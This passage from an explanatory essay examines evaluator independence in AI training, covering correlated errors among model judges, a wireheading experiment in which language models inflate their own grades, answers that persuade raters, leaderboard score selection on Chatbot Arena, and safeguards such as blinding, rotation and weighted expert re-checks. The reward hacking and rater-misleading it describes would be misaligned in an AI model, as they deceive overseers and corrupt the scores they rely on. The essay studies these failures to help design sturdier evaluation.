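The middle column shows the usual case for panels, which depends on the raters making different mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, a panel of any size stays at 70%.

The last column shows the results when an answer is persuasive enough to lower each rater's accuracy to 40%. The raters haven't conferred and their mistakes are still unrelated, but the answer misleads each of them separately, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Raters can therefore be independent of one another and still lack evaluator independence, which concerns their relation to the system.

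Panels of raters protect well against tricks that work on few people. If flattery sways 2% of raters, it will sway a majority in fewer than one in 10,000 five-person panels. But if a confident tone sways most raters, a panel won't help, and the company needs raters who know more or who see something other than the answer.

### Model judges make the same mistakes

Model judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, and a company might expect models from different developers to have different weaknesses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer.

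Kohli measured how strongly the models' errors went together and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. A company could not raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 independent votes, by adding more similar judges.

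The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. If the models had been just as accurate individually but made unrelated errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each consisted of models from different developers.

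Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, and 1.99 on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes as the model panels, but this estimate treats the people as interchangeable, and people also set the standard of correctness.

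Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. When they used one model's answers to mark another's, the first model overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted mistakes that it would also have made.

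Using judges with very different designs doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges, which explain their verdicts, with two systems that only return a probability for each permitted answer. When one of these systems, Jev, was most confidently wrong, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been unrelated. For the other system, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Part of the overlap may come from the judges interpreting the scales similarly, since most of them scored lower than the human raters did on most of the graded tests.

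Rao and Callison-Burch also tried sending only the uncertain cases to a second judge. This saved money, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

All these judges marked material that nobody had optimised to fool them. Training against a panel would probably make shared errors matter more, because a model would gain little by fooling one judge in nine but would get nearly full marks by fooling most of them. Researchers can also miss shared errors. The study of rubric training with a reference panel of three models counted a credit as undeserved only if all three rejected it, so its figures leave out any undeserved credit that even one of them would also have given.

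### A system that marks its own work

A system that sets its own score has no independent evaluator. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. After each answer, the model graded itself between 0 and 1. In one version of the training, this grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

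A model that grades its own work and whose honest grade would be 0.2 can gain 0.8 by writing 1 instead, every time, without getting better at the task. When one model set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. The self-awarded grades were less inflated for film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong.

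The grade was still unreliable when it was taken out of the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by 0.55 when it didn't. So a company that removed the incentive to inflate grades could still be misled if it used the assistant's grades of its own advice to decide which answers a doctor should review. The experiment covered only two small models and scored summaries by their overlap with a reference text, a crude measure of quality.

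### Blinding, rotation, re-checks and separate testers

A company with human raters has several ways to protect them, and each blocks a different kind of influence.

| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the rater from the system | Answers tailored to one person | Tricks that work on most people | The rater can't question the system |
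| Hiding the system's name from the rater | Leniency towards a familiar product | A style the rater recognises | The rater can't use what she knows about the system's habits |
| Rotating raters | Gradual changes in a rater's standards | Persuasion by the answer in front of her | Training new people, who know less about common faults |
| Random re-checks by slower experts | Persuasion and missing evidence, if the experts see more | Mistakes the experts share with the raters | Expert time and noisier scores |
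| Separate evaluators for the final test | Tricks learned from the training evaluators | Weaknesses that both groups have | A second group, which loses value with use |

A less obvious drawback of hiding a system's name is that raters can't use what they know about its behavior. In Lang and colleagues' model, concealing failed searches stops benefiting an assistant if the rater knows how often it does so, but she can apply that knowledge only if she can tell which assistant she is judging. Names also matter less than styles. Voters on Chatbot Arena, the public site for comparing models, don't see which model wrote which answer, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can still overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular there.

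Gujarat's old system already required rotation, limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory. False reporting was still widespread because the next firm had the same reasons to be lenient. For AI raters, rotation works only if the newcomers aren't already used to the assistant's style, and people who use the product at home may be. Duflo and colleagues add that longer assignments can be better when an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Likewise, a rater who has learned where an assistant tends to go wrong is valuable.

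Re-checks do the most against persuasion if the expert has something the rater lacked, such as the full record of the assistant's searches or a scan of the patient's heart. Their effect also depends on how the company uses them. Raters scored answer B at 0.85 and answer A at 0.70, although B's true benefit was 0.50 and A's was 0.80. Suppose experts see the true benefit and re-check one answer in five. If their score simply replaces the rater's on those answers, B averages 0.78 and A averages 0.72, so training still favours B.

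The company can instead give each re-check more weight. Let $r$ be the rater's score, $e$ the expert's score and $\rho$ the share of answers re-checked. An answer that nobody re-checks keeps the score $r$, and a re-checked one receives

$$r + \frac{e-r}{\rho}$$

On average, every answer then earns exactly $e$. A re-checked B gets $0.85 - 0.35/0.2 = -0.90$. Four scores of 0.85 and one of −0.90 average 0.50, which is B's true benefit, while A averages 0.80. So the company can remove the reward for misleading raters without paying experts to read every answer. But the correction makes scores noisier. B now gets either 0.85 or −0.90, so training needs more examples to find the average. The correction also fails if the assistant can tell which answers the experts will read.

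Separate testers can help a company notice that an assistant has learned to please its training raters, though they don't change what training rewards. This works only if the testers aren't pleased by the same things as the raters. OpenAI's checks on its sycophantic GPT-4o update were weak because the testers were pleased by the same things.

### How a test wears out

A final test is most informative the first time a company uses it. If the company changes the assistant after seeing the result and tests it again, the testers have begun to shape the assistant, and the company gradually starts selecting for their approval too.

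*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical versions will score about 3 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is a fair description of the gap, but a developer who may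 keep only the higher score benefits from this noise.

Developers can also train on what Arena's users ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks.

The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying that if testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for an attitude-based target, at least if the voters resemble the eventual users. But if the target is health, a model could gain votes either by giving better advice or by matching voters' tastes more closely.

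The voters' verdicts became less informative because developers selected and trained models to win their votes. These findings don't show that repeated judging made anyone a worse judge, because the site's voters are a changing public. A company that sends every draft of its health assistant to the same fifty doctors could also make their verdicts less informative by optimizing for them, even if the doctors' standards stayed the same.

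Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a few private versions at once, for example three. Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires developers to confirm that the version they test is the one they will release. This stops a company from testing one model and releasing another, but not from testing ten versions and choosing the one that scored highest by luck. To get a score unaffected by that luck, a company can keep some doctors in reserve and have them judge only the version it has already chosen, though it can use them this way only a few times.

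### Who checks the checkers?

Using experts to check the raters raises the question of who checks the experts. In Gujarat, colleges checked the auditors, and mostly the same colleges took the final measurements showing that pollution had fallen. The evidence that the reform worked therefore depends on the colleges too. They had less reason to lie than the auditors because the factories didn't hire them, and they measured with instruments. Duflo and colleagues still warn that the results could weaken in the long run if the colleges began to collude with auditors.

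An extra check helps only if it catches mistakes the earlier checks miss. Suppose raters approve 30 misleading answers and experts catch 80% of them, leaving 6. A second group of experts with different weaknesses might catch 80% of those, leaving about one. If the second group trained at the same hospitals and shares the first group's blind spots, it will miss most of the 6, however senior its members are.

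Comparing the checkers' answers reveals some errors, since two experts who contradict each other can't both be right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) applies this idea to model judges, working out every combination of right and wrong verdicts that is logically possible given their answers. In some of these combinations the judges share their errors, so consistency alone can't establish that they are right.

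A company can learn more by testing its checkers on cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The company could similarly mix old chest pain cases into the experts' work, without saying which they are, and compare the verdicts with what later scans found. For this kind of question, checking can stop at the scan because no further expert has to approve its result. The company would still depend on whoever read the scans, but those people never saw the assistant's advice.

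This works only for faults that doctors noticed or follow-ups recorded in earlier cases. It will miss any mistake the assistant learns to make that nobody has found yet. A good such as self-worth has no equivalent of the scan. A company could pay a second psychologist to review the first one's verdict on a conversation, and a third to review the second's, but all three would be reading the same conversation.
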